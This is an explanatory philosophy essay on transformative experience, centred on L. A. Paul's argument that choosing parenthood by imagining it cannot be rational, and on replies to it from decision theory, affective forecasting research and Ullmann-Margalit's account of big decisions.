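# Transformative experience: learning what something is like and changing what one values

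## Two ways an experience can change a person

In the philosophy of decision-making, a transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way and also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Someone without children may have babysat and shared meals with toddlers, and still be sure that they much prefer an evening out with friends to an evening at home with a child. A year after having a child, they prefer the evening at home. They turn down invitations they would once have moved a work trip for, and it does not feel like a sacrifice. *Transformative Experiences* (2025), an introductory essay from 1000-Word Philosophy, similarly describes parents who used to love partying and now prefer a quiet life.

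Perhaps the parent found out what a child is worth to them. They had always wanted close, absorbing company, but had wrong ideas, or none, about whether a child of their own would provide it. Or perhaps the parent came to care about something else. In that case, they had made no mistake before the birth. The evening with friends really was better for them then, and the birth changed what they wanted. Here, learning means that a person's beliefs or understanding change while their most basic wants stay the same, and value change means that the basic wants themselves change.

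The friends cannot tell which of these happened, since they get the same refusals either way. The parent's own account may not settle it either. In *Predicting Parental Emotional Changes?*, the blogger jefftk recalls that the baby was far more cuddly and interesting than expected, which sounds like a discovery. Over the next few months, jefftk also noticed a different disposition towards children in general and strong reactions to reading about harm to them, which sounds more like a new concern. The post also quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who attributes a similar change partly to chemistry and compares it to someone flipping a switch.

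### Paul's definitions and the four combinations

The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced terms for two ways an experience can change a person in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Friedman (2015) quotes both definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative (transformative of what a person knows) when it teaches her "something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience". It is personally transformative when it significantly changes a person's point of view, thereby "substantially revising your core preferences or revising how you experience being yourself". An experience that does both is called simply transformative.

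An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, that is, how it feels from the inside. Paul ties this knowledge to what she calls subjective value, the value an outcome has for a person because of what it is like to live it. On her view, someone who has no idea what an outcome is like also has no good idea of its subjective value.

An experience can have either effect without the other, so there are four combinations.

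| | Core preferences stay the same | Core preferences change |
|---|---|---|
| **The person learns what something is like** | A first taste of Vegemite | Becoming a parent |
| **The person learns nothing of that sort** | An ordinary day | Values shifting in a job the person already knows well |

Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is David Lewis's example of something whose taste nobody can learn from a description. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, uses the example and notes that tasting Vegemite rarely changes anyone personally, except perhaps Australians who have been away from home for a long time. The example also shows that whether an experience changes someone in either way depends on the person as well as the experience, because somebody who grew up eating Vegemite learns nothing new by tasting it again.

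Even a small experience can reverse a ranking. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between ripe pineapple and ripe durian for breakfast. The traveller likes pineapple and has never tried durian, which some people compare to ambrosia and others to a dead rat. Suppose they eat pineapple all week, try durian on the last day and prefer it from then on. Nobody would say that their values had changed, because they had always wanted a breakfast they would enjoy and had now found out which one it was. If the parent's reversal is learning, it is the same kind of learning on a much larger scale.

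A person's values can also change without any new kind of experience. A solicitor who has spent fifteen years in the same practice, for example, knows what a hearing feels like and what it is like to lose one. Over several years of familiar work, the solicitor may still come to care less about winning and a great deal about looking after the junior staff. Social surroundings may be enough to cause such a change. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join, and a solicitor's values may drift in the same way as colleagues come and go.

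This example is the least secure of the four. The solicitor now knows what it is like to be someone who cares about juniors, so one could argue that every value change brings a little what-it's-like knowledge. Randell (2023) raises a different challenge in *Familiar transformative experiences*, arguing that even a familiar experience can teach someone something new if a change in their perspective or social environment lets them appreciate parts of it they had missed. The example still holds if the knowledge did not produce the change, but how often that is so is an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows that new knowledge may cause a personal transformation or merely accompany it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes whether the knowledge has to come first among its questions for future experiments.

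Becoming a parent teaches people what something is like and, for most though not all of them, also changes what they value. Paul points to the first sight and touch of one's own newborn, the exhaustion and intensity of the care, and the hormonal changes that mothers and, to a lesser degree, fathers go through. She grants that some people's core preferences stay the same. But if nobody can know in advance what having a child is like, then nobody can know in advance whether their own core preferences will change. Other philosophers think that a prospective parent can know much more than this.

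An ordinary day is not transformative under Paul's definition, because the definition is about kinds of experience and an ordinary day is a familiar kind. No two days are quite alike, so each one does teach something that no other could, but only in a pedantic sense.

The parent learned something and came to care about different things. Either change, or both together, could have reversed the parent's ranking of evenings, so classifying parenthood as both kinds of change does not explain the reversal. Separating their effects requires an account of how a person's preferences depend on their beliefs.

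### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice with two sets of numbers. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number for how strongly the person values an outcome. Villiger (2024) describes the procedure in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the field. For each option, the person assigns a value to every possible outcome, judges how probable each outcome is, multiplies each value by its probability, and adds the products to get the option's expected utility. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

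Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, work through the case of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. The applicant has a credence of 0.4 that the university would accept them. Getting in is worth 20 to them, counting the effort of applying. Putting in the effort for nothing is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The expected utility of applying is

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

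and since 2 is more than 0, they should apply.

Two changes could put this applicant off. If they hear that the university has cut its intake, and their credence in getting in drops to 0.3, the total becomes 6 − 7 = −1. If the odds stay the same but they lose some interest in a degree, so that getting in is worth only 10 to them, the total becomes 4 − 6 = −2. In both cases they leave the application form blank, and anyone who sees only the form cannot tell whether their credence changed or the value they place on getting in.

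Learning can change a person's utilities as well as their credences, so a change in utility is not always a change in values. Suppose a place at university had a utility of 20 for an applicant only because of the salary it would lead to. If that utility fell to 10 because the applicant read that graduate salaries had collapsed, the fall was a result of learning.

Decision theory also doesn't explain where a person's utilities came from. Friedman stresses that it applies to anyone who has credences and utilities, perhaps with some requirement that they be consistent, and that it doesn't require a person's preferences to rest on good information. By its standards, the parent was right to go out with friends before the birth and is right to stay in now.

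### Fundamental and derived preferences

The salary example requires a distinction between preferences that rest on other preferences and preferences that do not. Strohmaier and Messerli introduce it with two lottery tickets. Someone holds one in each hand and lets you choose. You do not care which you get. Then you learn that the ticket in the left hand is this week's winner, and now you strongly prefer it. You wanted a winning ticket all along but did not know which one it was.

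Your new preference for the left-hand ticket is derived, because you hold it on the basis of another preference together with a belief about the world. A fundamental preference does not rest on another preference and a belief in this way. A rough test is to keep asking the person why until they run out of reasons and say that they just like one thing more than the other, as someone might just prefer the smell of old books to that of Chanel No. 5. That preference may well have a cause, such as happy hours with a second-hand book in childhood, but the cause is not a further preference from which it follows.

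The same preference can be fundamental in one person and derived in another. Strohmaier and Messerli mention people who want to obey God because they want to do good and believe that God commands what is good, and others who want to do good because they want to obey God. A preference can also seem to be both at once. For example, a citizen may prefer democracy to authoritarian rule both for its own sake and because they think it reduces corruption, and would still prefer it if they turned out to be wrong about corruption.

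This distinction makes the two readings of the parent more exact. If the parent learned something, the old ranking was derived from a preference for absorbing company over dull company and a belief that small children are dull company. The birth corrected that belief, at least about this child, and the ranking changed as a result. If the parent's values changed, a preference that rested on nothing else has changed. For example, they now want this child's company for its own sake, and no preference they held before, combined with any fact they have since discovered, would have led them to want it.

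The reversed ranking does not show which of these is true, because a person can lose a derived preference by losing either the belief or the more basic preference behind it. In the lottery case, you would stop wanting the left-hand ticket if you heard that the draw had been a hoax, or if you stopped preferring wealth to poverty.

Even if a parent learned something, their fundamental preferences may also have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who learns from a letter that someone they love has died, and who then has no appetite for company. The information in the letter caused the change, but the person did not conclude from the death that parties are less fun than they had supposed. The news affected them more as a shock than as a premise, and it changed a fundamental preference. Parenthood may work like this in part. A parent can learn a great deal in the first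 month and come to want different things because of it, without the new wants following from anything they wanted before.

Much of economics and political science does not allow for such a change. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) describe the usual assumption that a person's fundamental preferences are fixed and that they start to choose differently only because they have acquired new information. They call this assumption elegant and parsimonious but object that it leaves out changes that come from experience or psychology rather than information. There is a long-running argument about how far a theorist could still redescribe the parent as someone who has only acquired new information.

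### Where the idea came from

Paul combined two mostly separate lines of thought. One concerns knowledge. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argues that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it, not knowing a fact. Paul takes no side on that, and needs only the practical point that people get this knowledge, whatever it is, by having the experience.

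The other line of work concerns choice. In her essay *Opting* (1984–85), Ullmann-Margalit singled out "big" decisions, the ones that transform the person who makes them. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she suggested that decision theory might be like Newtonian physics, reliable for things of medium size but less so at the extremes. Villiger finds both kinds of effect in moral philosophy well before Paul, in Henry Sidgwick's work of 1907 and in papers by David Sobel and Connie Rosati in the 1990s. In his view, Paul's 2014 book was the first to connect the two effects in depth. In it, Paul defined a single concept that requires both and argued that together they create a special problem for rational choice.

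### Acting on the later wish

Which reading is right also matters to the people around the parent. Suppose that before the birth the parent told a sister, "If I ever try to get out of our yearly trip with our old friends, don't listen. Just put me in the car." When the trip comes, the parent wants to stay at home with the baby. If the parent has learned something, the sister can set the old instruction aside without guilt, because it rested on a false belief and the earlier self would have withdrawn it on finding that out. If the parent's values have changed, the earlier self was not mistaken. They foresaw the change and asked for help against it, so a sister who respects the later wish is siding with the later self against the earlier one.

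Ullmann-Margalit reports a similar case. A man put off having children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. His earlier self had a preference about which preferences to have, but his later self abandoned it and approved of the result. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

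The distinction also matters to a childless friend who asks the parent for advice. If the parent has learned what life with a child is like, a friend with similar tastes has some reason to expect to discover the same thing. But if the parent's values have changed, their enthusiasm mostly shows what parents enjoy. Paul makes this point with the vampires in her first chapter, who all love their new life and recommend it to their human friends, but who now have the preferences of vampires.

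The sister has a motive to interpret the change as learning, because she can then do what the parent is asking for today without overruling anybody. She therefore has reason to want some evidence for that interpretation.

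## What cannot be known before the experience

The parent's sister had to interpret a change that had already happened. Before the birth, the parent had to decide whether to have a child without ever having had one. Most people making this decision try to picture what life with a child would be like for them. Paul argues that choosing this way is not rational, whatever they decide.

### Mary's room

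Paul describes a couple who are personally, financially and physically able to have a child. They imagine life with a child and life without one, and choose whichever seems better. Guides for prospective parents recommend much the same thing, suggesting for example that people ask how they see themselves in five and ten years. In effect, the couple are estimating the subjective value of each option. Paul's standard of rationality allows for approximation, ignorance and mistaken beliefs, but requires them to assign at least a rough value to each important outcome.

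Paul's reason for thinking that the couple cannot meet even this standard comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact, including all those about light, eyes and brains. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn for the first time what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue that the physical facts leave something out. For Paul, the important point is that nothing in Mary's earlier life could have taught her what seeing red was like.

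Paul then asks how Mary could decide whether to leave the room. Seeing red might delight or terrify her. Even if someone told her it would terrify her, she would not know how intense the terror would be. So she cannot say how good or bad seeing red would be for her, and she would have no evidence for any number she assigned to it.

According to Paul, someone who has never had a child is in Mary's position. They may have held babies and changed nappies, but she regards looking after other people's children as different in kind from having one's own, and notes that people can dislike the first and love the second. Past experience is not what she calls "projectable" here, meaning that a person cannot work out how having a child will feel from what they have already felt.

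Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, reduces the central part of the argument to two premises and a conclusion. For parenthood, they are:

1. You can know what it is like to have a child only if you have had one.
2. You can determine the subjective value of having a child, even approximately, only if you know what it is like.
3. So you can determine that value, even approximately, only if you have had a child.

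The link between value and knowledge in the second line depends on how Paul thinks people find subjective values. Villiger explains that, on Paul's view, a person has to mentally simulate the outcome, imagining what it would be like to live it, and then judge how good that would be. People can do this for a holiday in a place they know well, but Mary cannot do it for seeing red because she has never seen it.

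The couple know other things about parenthood, such as that it costs money and reduces sleep. Paul replies that the experience of having the child might be so good or so bad that it would "swamp" everything else. The couple would then be comparing two options without knowing the value that could matter most.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, but Paul thinks they don't help. In an unfamiliar restaurant, a cautious diner can follow the maximin rule and pick the dish whose worst version is least bad, while a bolder diner can follow the maximax rule and pick the dish whose best version is best. Both can judge these outcomes because they have eaten steak and seafood before. The rules don't require probabilities, but they do require a value for each outcome, and a visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't assign one. The philosopher Elizabeth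 Harman suggested listing "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as separate outcomes. Paul answers that the visitor would still need to know how delicious or how disgusting, and that this takes experience.

### What follows about having children

Paul's conclusion applies both to having a child and to staying childless. Someone who stays childless because they picture a miserable life with a toddler has chosen no more rationally than someone who has a child because they picture a happy one. But the conclusion applies only to choices based on what people imagine parenthood would be like. People used to have children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, and her argument doesn't cover reasons like those. She allows that moral considerations may deserve a larger part in the decision. She also doesn't claim that people who imagine parenthood will misjudge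 its value, only that they are guessing.

Paul asks people not to tell themselves afterwards that they knew how their choice about having children would turn out. She does not say that having children is right or wrong, or that anyone should be unhappy with their choice. Her argument has its most uncomfortable consequence for people who want a child and cannot have one. It implies that their grief is not rational if they grieve because they think a child would have given them the experiences they wanted. She accepts this, and adds that it does not make the grief wrong, blameworthy or "subjectively unreasonable".

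How serious the problem is depends partly on what decision theory is for. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that it arises only if the theory treats utilities as something real in a person's mind, and not just a summary of how the person chooses. The theory must also require a rational person to reason from those utilities, and not merely end up with the option that in fact has the highest expected utility. Villiger illustrates the alternative with someone who resolves to start trying for a child if it rains on their next birthday. If having a child did maximise their expected utility, a theory that evaluates only choices would count their choice as rational. That seems a poor reason to dismiss Paul, though, because people agonising over whether to have a child want to know how to think about it, and such a theory is of little use to them.

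### Does the choice have to depend on how it feels?

Some critics object to Paul's starting point. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, note that her conclusion assumes what she sees as the cultural paradigm of rational choice. Villiger counts them among several philosophers who think people can often choose rationally on grounds other than how an outcome feels, unless they are "texture fetishists", who care mainly about that feeling. A couple might want a child because they think raising someone is a worthwhile thing to do with twenty years, without any firm view of how those years will feel. Antti Kauppinen goes further and argues that subjective value is irrelevant to such choices, which should rest on something objectively valuable that builds on a person's past efforts and commitments.

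It is hard to believe that what the twenty years would be like is irrelevant to the couple's decision. If they turned out to be years of despair, the couple would have had a strong reason not to begin them, however worthwhile the project. Villiger defends Paul on this point, arguing that an unknown subjective value can always swamp the values a person is able to assess. But that does not show that it is likely to do so. People drive to run errands, although a crash would swamp the value of any of them, because they have some idea of how rare crashes are. The couple would need a similar idea of how rare the despair is. The possibility of swamping is also a problem for Paul's own proposal that people can choose parenthood to discover what it is like, since the experience might swamp the value of the discovery too.

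### Similar experiences and imagination

Most people who consider having a child care how it will feel, and many philosophers think they can find out a good deal beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives a person at least some evidence. Meena Krishnamurthy adds babysitting, and even raising a cat. Amy Kind holds that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting, and that someone with a good enough imagination can scale up from babysitting to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly thinks we often go wrong simply because details have not occurred to us. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though they could have worked this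 out without being a giraffe.

According to Cath, Paul replies to Harman that her examples sound like alloparenting, which is a kind of parenting. If so, Harman had already had the transformative experience before she had a child. This may be the right account of Harman's history, but it would be a bad general strategy. If every experience that teaches someone about parenthood counts as parenthood, then the claim that nobody can learn about it in advance is true only because of how Paul uses the word. Cath thinks that, in any case, many similar experiences that nobody would call parenting still give a person partial knowledge.

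Cath's own objection is that the phrase "know what it is like" means something different in each premise. He distinguishes three grades of this knowledge, using the example of going to war. A veteran has gold knowledge, based on direct acquaintance with the experience. Someone who has only read books and listened to veterans has bronze. An ambulance officer who reads a war memoir has silver, because they can connect what it describes with their memories of treating people in shock with traumatic injuries.

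If Paul means gold knowledge, her first premise is true by definition, because only parents can have gold knowledge of parenthood. But her second premise then has to be that nobody can even roughly judge the value of parenthood without gold knowledge, and Cath sees no reason to believe that. If Paul means silver or bronze knowledge, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is false, because childless people can have both kinds. The argument needs a single meaning that makes both premises true, and Cath doubts there is one.

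Paul could insist that a model built from similar experiences is too imperfect to guide a rational choice, and Cath's answer to this is the best part of his paper. He imagines Stephanie, who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye and is deciding whether to go again. Paul allows that she can choose rationally by imagining another week there. But the week she imagines lacks much of what she would see and feel, just as picturing a friend's face falls well short of seeing it. If an imperfect model built from memories of the same experience can be good enough, then in principle so can one built from similar experiences.

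A defender of Paul might say that the childless person's model leaves out exactly what matters, such as the particular love people feel for their own newborn. Cath replies that childless people have loved and worried about others, and that those feelings have something in common with a parent's. He also compares childless people with the parent of an eight-year-old trying to remember how the newborn months felt. The parent's memory leaves out a lot too, but hardly anyone would say the parent has no idea what those months were worth.

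Cath accepts that his objection fails for radically new sensory experiences. In Paul's example, a blind saxophonist has one chance at surgery to gain sight, and nothing he has heard or touched is similar enough to seeing for him to model it usefully. The argument therefore stands for Mary. For parenthood, Cath proposes asking whether the experience is transformative for a particular person, given how well that person can currently model it. An only child who has never held a baby may be close to Mary's position, but someone who brought up three younger brothers can model parenthood much better.

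A person can also infer how much they will like something without imagining it vividly. Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman (2020) model someone who comes across a yellow grape for the first time. Their computer model arranges foods in a tree, with grapes under fruit and fruit under food, and gives each food a shape, a colour and a yes or no for each of five basic tastes. Neighbours on the tree tend to share shape and taste more than colour. The simulated eater has already had green grapes and green broccoli. The model groups the yellow object with the grapes because of its shape, and predicts that it will taste similar and be about as enjoyable as a green grape. This part of their work shows that such reasoning can be made exact, but it involved no human subjects. The reasoning also depends on having a close neighbour on the tree, so it works well for a new grape and less well for durian,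 and it is not obvious what the close neighbours of having a first child would be.

### How well people forecast

Cath's comparison with Stephanie leaves open how good anyone's imagined models are. Psychologists study this in research on affective forecasting, where they ask people to predict how an event will make them feel and compare the predictions with how they do feel. Mathony and Messerli (2022) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis to test whether people forecast worse when the outcome is transformative. According to Villiger, people's forecasts are no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. Cath adds that the forecasts were inaccurate in both cases.

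People's forecasts are no worse for unfamiliar outcomes than for familiar ones, but they should be if Paul is right that unfamiliarity cuts people off from the value of an outcome. This is awkward for her because she thinks people can rationally choose a familiar outcome by imagining it. The result offers little reassurance to a couple planning a family, though, since it means only that they will forecast about as badly as people usually do. Cath points to a reply Paul could make. Mathony and Messerli assume a tight link between being able to simulate an experience and being able to predict how happy it will make you, and Paul could deny that link. Someone might correctly predict that they will be happy with a child and still have no idea what that happiness will be like.

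### Learning the value from other people

A person may be able to put a value on an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of epistemically transformative experiences, and that deciding whether to have one therefore involves no special difficulty. For example, suppose you cannot guess what is in a sealed box, but a friend who knows your tastes has looked inside and tells you that you would happily pay a month's salary for it. You can then put a rough value on the box without knowing what it contains.

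Paul compares the prospective parent to someone who cannot work out the utility of winning a lottery because they do not know what the prize is. But that person may not need to know what the prize is if they have good evidence of what it would be worth to them. Paul grants one case of this kind, in which a perfect physical duplicate of you has a child and tells you what values to assign. She thinks that the duplicate probably couldn't teach you what having a child is like, but that you could then use decision theory in the normal way. She sets the case aside as science fiction, but it is an important concession because it means that someone can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. The remaining question is how much you can learn from people who are less like you than a duplicate.

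Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, thinks that people can learn enough beforehand to form reasonable expectations. He grants Paul that nobody knows in advance what having a child is like, and that what it feels like outweighs everything else. But he says a person only needs to know whether the feeling will be good or bad overall, and statistical facts connect people's characteristics with how they will find an experience. For example, a "supertaster", who has unusually many and sensitive taste buds, can safely predict that they will dislike Vegemite because it is very salty. For parenthood, Sharadin cites research that links depression in parents to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and links those disorders to more stress and lower well-being in the parents. Someone who is depressed therefore has some reason, though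 not a decisive one, to expect that having a child now would go badly for them.

Knowing whether an experience will be good or bad is enough to decide whether to have it only if the experience is certain to outweigh everything else. Paul says that it might outweigh everything else. A couple who expect to enjoy parenthood, but also expect it to end one of their careers, need to know how much they would enjoy it to decide whether to have a child.

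### Treating one's own utility as an unknown

Pettigrew offers a way to include the amounts. Decision theorists usually apply expected utility to uncertainty about the outside world, such as whether an adoption agency will accept an application. Pettigrew also applies it to uncertainty about one's own future utility, using a method he calls fine-graining. Someone deciding whether to adopt replaces the single outcome "I become a parent", whose value they don't know, with several more specific ones, such as "I become a parent and it is worth 10 to me". They know the value of each of these because the description includes it, and they can use credences to represent their uncertainty about which one will come true.

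Other people's reports can then guide the credences. Suppose that 60% of comparable people report that being a parent has a value of 10 for them, 30% report 0 and 10% report −20. Someone who adopts those percentages as their own credences gets an expected utility of

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6 + 0 − 2 = 4

and should have a child if remaining childless is worth less than 4 to them. The size of the bad outcomes matters as well as their number. In Pettigrew's own illustration, 10% of parents give parenthood a value of 10, 60% give it 3 and 30% give it −12. Seven parents in ten are glad of it, but the total is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8.

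Paul's reply to Harman about Vegemite might seem to apply here too, since it is unclear what a 10 means to somebody who has never felt it. Pettigrew answers that the theory requires people to know how much they value an outcome, not what it is like. Parents can convey how much they value parenthood by comparing it with things the childless person already knows. He describes some parents who value it more than anything else in their lives, and others who value it no more than a close friendship or success at work. These comparisons are rough, but Paul's own standard requires only a rough value.

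Real percentages are harder to find. When Paul reviewed the research in 2015, many measures suggested that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average than other people, while one study found that fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not. She called the evidence mixed and controversial. An average over all parents may also be a poor guide to any particular parent's satisfaction.

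### Moss on comparable people

The philosopher Sarah Moss has turned this last worry into an objection. As Pettigrew explains it, she holds that a credence, like a belief, can amount to knowledge, and that only credences that do can give a person reasons to act. In his example, about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but a stranger who knew only that figure would not know that Pettigrew had a 0.7% chance of dying. Pettigrew was a 35-year-old man, and the stranger could not rule out that the rate was quite different in another reference class, meaning another group he belonged to, such as 35-year-olds or men.

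Prospective parents also belong to many reference classes. Suppose you are an anxious person, and that among anxious parents only 30% report a value of 10, while 30% report 0 and 40% report −20. The expected utility is then 3 + 0 − 8 = −5, which reverses the advice. If you cannot rule out figures like these, you do not know that the figures for parents in general apply to you. In Moss's view, the total of 4 is then no reason for you to have a child.

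Pettigrew agrees that it would be a mistake to copy the figures for all parents while knowing that anxiety might make a difference, but he thinks the remedy is to include that doubt in the calculation. Perhaps your credence is 0.7 that anxious parents are much like other parents, and 0.3 that they are like the gloomier group. Your expected utility is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, which is still positive but much lower than 4. Because the calculation already accounts for the gloomier group, you don't have to rule it out first.

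Moss could reply that your new credences still are not knowledge, because some trait you never thought of may affect how you will take to parenthood. Pettigrew answers that this sets the standard too high. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone facing an important enough decision could know that rain was at least 50% likely, because hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain. He also notes that Moss's objection applies to a doctor whose treatment cured 98% of the patients in a trial, since her own patient may belong to a group that does worse. If Moss is right, the difficulty affects most important decisions based on statistical evidence, and, contrary to what Paul thought, new kinds of experience play no special role in it.

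I would say Pettigrew has the stronger argument here, except that his method requires sensible credences about how one's own group differs from others. Many people have little evidence about this beyond the experiences of a dozen friends with children.

### Paul's objection from authenticity

Paul has a different objection to choosing by statistics. She thinks people who leave their own perspective out of a choice are alienated from it, and that the choice is not authentically theirs. Pettigrew quotes her warning that they face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". In Paul's example, Anne has always thought a child would make her miserable, but has one after learning that parents are generally better off. Paul finds this a bizarre way to decide, even if the figures are right. She concludes that prospective parents have two unattractive options: ignore their own feelings about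 having a child and choose rationally, or follow those feelings and not choose rationally.

Pettigrew replies that Anne consults other parents because their reports are evidence about her own utilities. She is not deferring to their values, unlike someone who adopts the majority's moral opinions because they cannot make up their own mind. This is a good answer if Paul's worry is that the evidence concerns the wrong people. But according to Villiger, Paul thinks a choice would be inauthentic even if the person knew the exact subjective value of each option without having simulated it. Better evidence could not meet that demand. It is also hard to see it as a demand of rationality, since a person who knew those values and chose the better option would not be making a mistake.

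A simpler explanation for why Anne's decision seems bizarre is that she has ignored her own dread, which is evidence. Sharadin points out that even if people learn little about parenthood by imagining it, they learn something about themselves from how they react, and what they are like affects how they will experience it. Anne should ask how things went for parents who had also dreaded it. Her feelings would then count in the decision, and she would not have to choose between them and the statistics. Villiger develops a similar account, in which people combine testimony with reflection on their own past and present desires. He argues that a choice made this way can be both rational and authentic in Paul's sense.

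### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Pettigrew's calculation treats the prospective parent as someone who doesn't know which of several outcomes will happen, which is the standard case that decision theory was built for. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, think the parent's situation is less ordinary than that, because the parent doesn't even know what all the possible outcomes are. When the parent has the child, they experience what Steele and Stefánsson call awareness growth, which means they become aware of possibilities that were missing from their picture of how the world might be.

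An experience can reveal something a person had never considered in either of two ways. New parents might discover a kind of tiredness they had never imagined, one that still lets them function reasonably well. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion, because it adds a possibility to those the parents already had in mind. Parents might also discover that their enjoyment of a child's company depends on how sociable the child is, when it had never occurred to them that sociability mattered. This is refinement, because it divides what they had thought of as one outcome into several.

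Someone who expects such surprises can add one more entry to their list of possibilities, a "catch-all" for whatever they have failed to think of. The difficulty is to give it a value. Steele and Stefánsson suggest asking how someone exactly like yourself, except for being more aware, would value it. If you knew the answer, you should adopt it. If you don't, then in simple cases you should take the average of the possible answers, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

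value now = sum of (credence in each later valuation × the value it gives)

Suppose you have a credence of 0.6 that your more aware self would value the unforeseen part of parenthood at 5, and a credence of 0.4 that the value would be −5. This unforeseen part, the catch-all, is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1 to you now. This is the simple case, in which you are sure that your awareness will grow and nothing else about you will change, you expect your probabilities for the events to stay the same, and you don't mind which valuation you end up with.

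Steele and Stefánsson think that people can draw on earlier decisions of a similar kind to form credences about how they would value something they cannot describe. Someone who has changed careers a few times may have found that the surprises were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad, and can expect the same of the next change. This approach is more discriminating than the rule they find in work by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, that the unexpected is always bad. But it again raises Moss's question about reference classes. Someone who has changed careers three times but never had a child has to decide whether the surprises of changing jobs are any guide to those of becoming a parent.

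Steele and Stefánsson improve on Paul's comparison with Mary. They explain why becoming a parent can feel like more than finding out which of several expected things has happened, without implying that nobody can plan for it. However, their method assumes that the later self differs from the earlier one only by being more aware, or at least more enlightened. They accept that a personal transformation might instead produce "an entirely different self", to whom the earlier self has no reason to defer. A prospective parent who takes their advice therefore has to judge which possible later selves would only understand more and which would want different things.

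## How an experience changes what a person values

A prospective parent needs some idea of what a change of values is, and what causes it, to judge which of their possible later selves would want different things. Small changes in preference, such as going off coffee during a pregnancy, don't amount to personal transformation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's core preferences, their life goals, or the way they move through the world must change. After the birth, the parent may put an evening with the child ahead of almost anything else, lose interest in a promotion they had pursued for ten years, and find that they can't read on a train while somebody's baby is crying.

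By Paul's definition, a change in someone's sense of being themselves is enough for a personal transformation, even if their values stay the same. A widower may want everything he wanted before and still have been transformed, because he no longer feels like the same person.

A change can also begin with something deeper than a person's values. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, counts a change as radical if it alters several of a person's core values or some deeper feature of their psychology, such as one of the "big five" personality traits. A deeper change usually changes the person's values too. For example, an outgoing person who becomes withdrawn will come to want quieter evenings without having reconsidered how they like to spend them.

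### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit approached personal transformation through the decisions that lead to it. Small decisions are at one end of her scale, such as taking one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets, where there is nothing to deliberate about. Ordinary decisions are in the middle. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) gives the example of planning the week's groceries, which a shopper can do by weighing fairly stable tastes against prices. Big decisions are at the far end, and Ullmann-Margalit says that a person who knowingly faces one is "opting".

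Opting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, has four features. The choice is likely to transform the person's beliefs and utilities abruptly. It is irrevocable, or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person knows both of these things and believes that they have a real choice. Finally, the person continues to think about the option they rejected. Someone who gave up a career as a concert pianist for nuclear physics may keep comparing their life with the one they would have had as a pianist. Her other examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved.

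Emigrating or having a child is irrevocable partly for practical reasons, since emigrants sell their houses and parents cannot return a child. But Ullmann-Margalit also thinks that going back may make no sense, because the person who would go back is no longer the person who left. They can wish to be back where they started, but only in the way one might wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild.

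On Ullmann-Margalit's account, a big decision changes a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires from which they reason. Ordinary learning changes this base too, but in an orderly way. When the university applicant hears that the intake has shrunk, they can work out from their old credences and the news what else they should now believe. She thinks a big decision also alters how a person comes to assign credences and utilities. She compares this to the sudden switch when the background of a picture becomes the figure. A new parent, for example, may start to notice stairs, sockets and garden ponds as hazards. A person who is opting knows that a switch like this is coming but cannot tell what the world will look like after it, and has to choose from within "the prison of his present rationality base". She concludes that the usual notion of rational choice does not cover opting,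 though she thinks people can still opt reasonably, for instance by taking small steps.

Two other kinds of big change lack part of the awareness that opting requires.

| | Does the person know the change is big? | Does the person think they have a real choice? |
|---|---|---|
| **Opting** | Yes | Yes |
| **Converting** | Yes | No |
| **Drifting** | No | Yes, but only a series of small ones |

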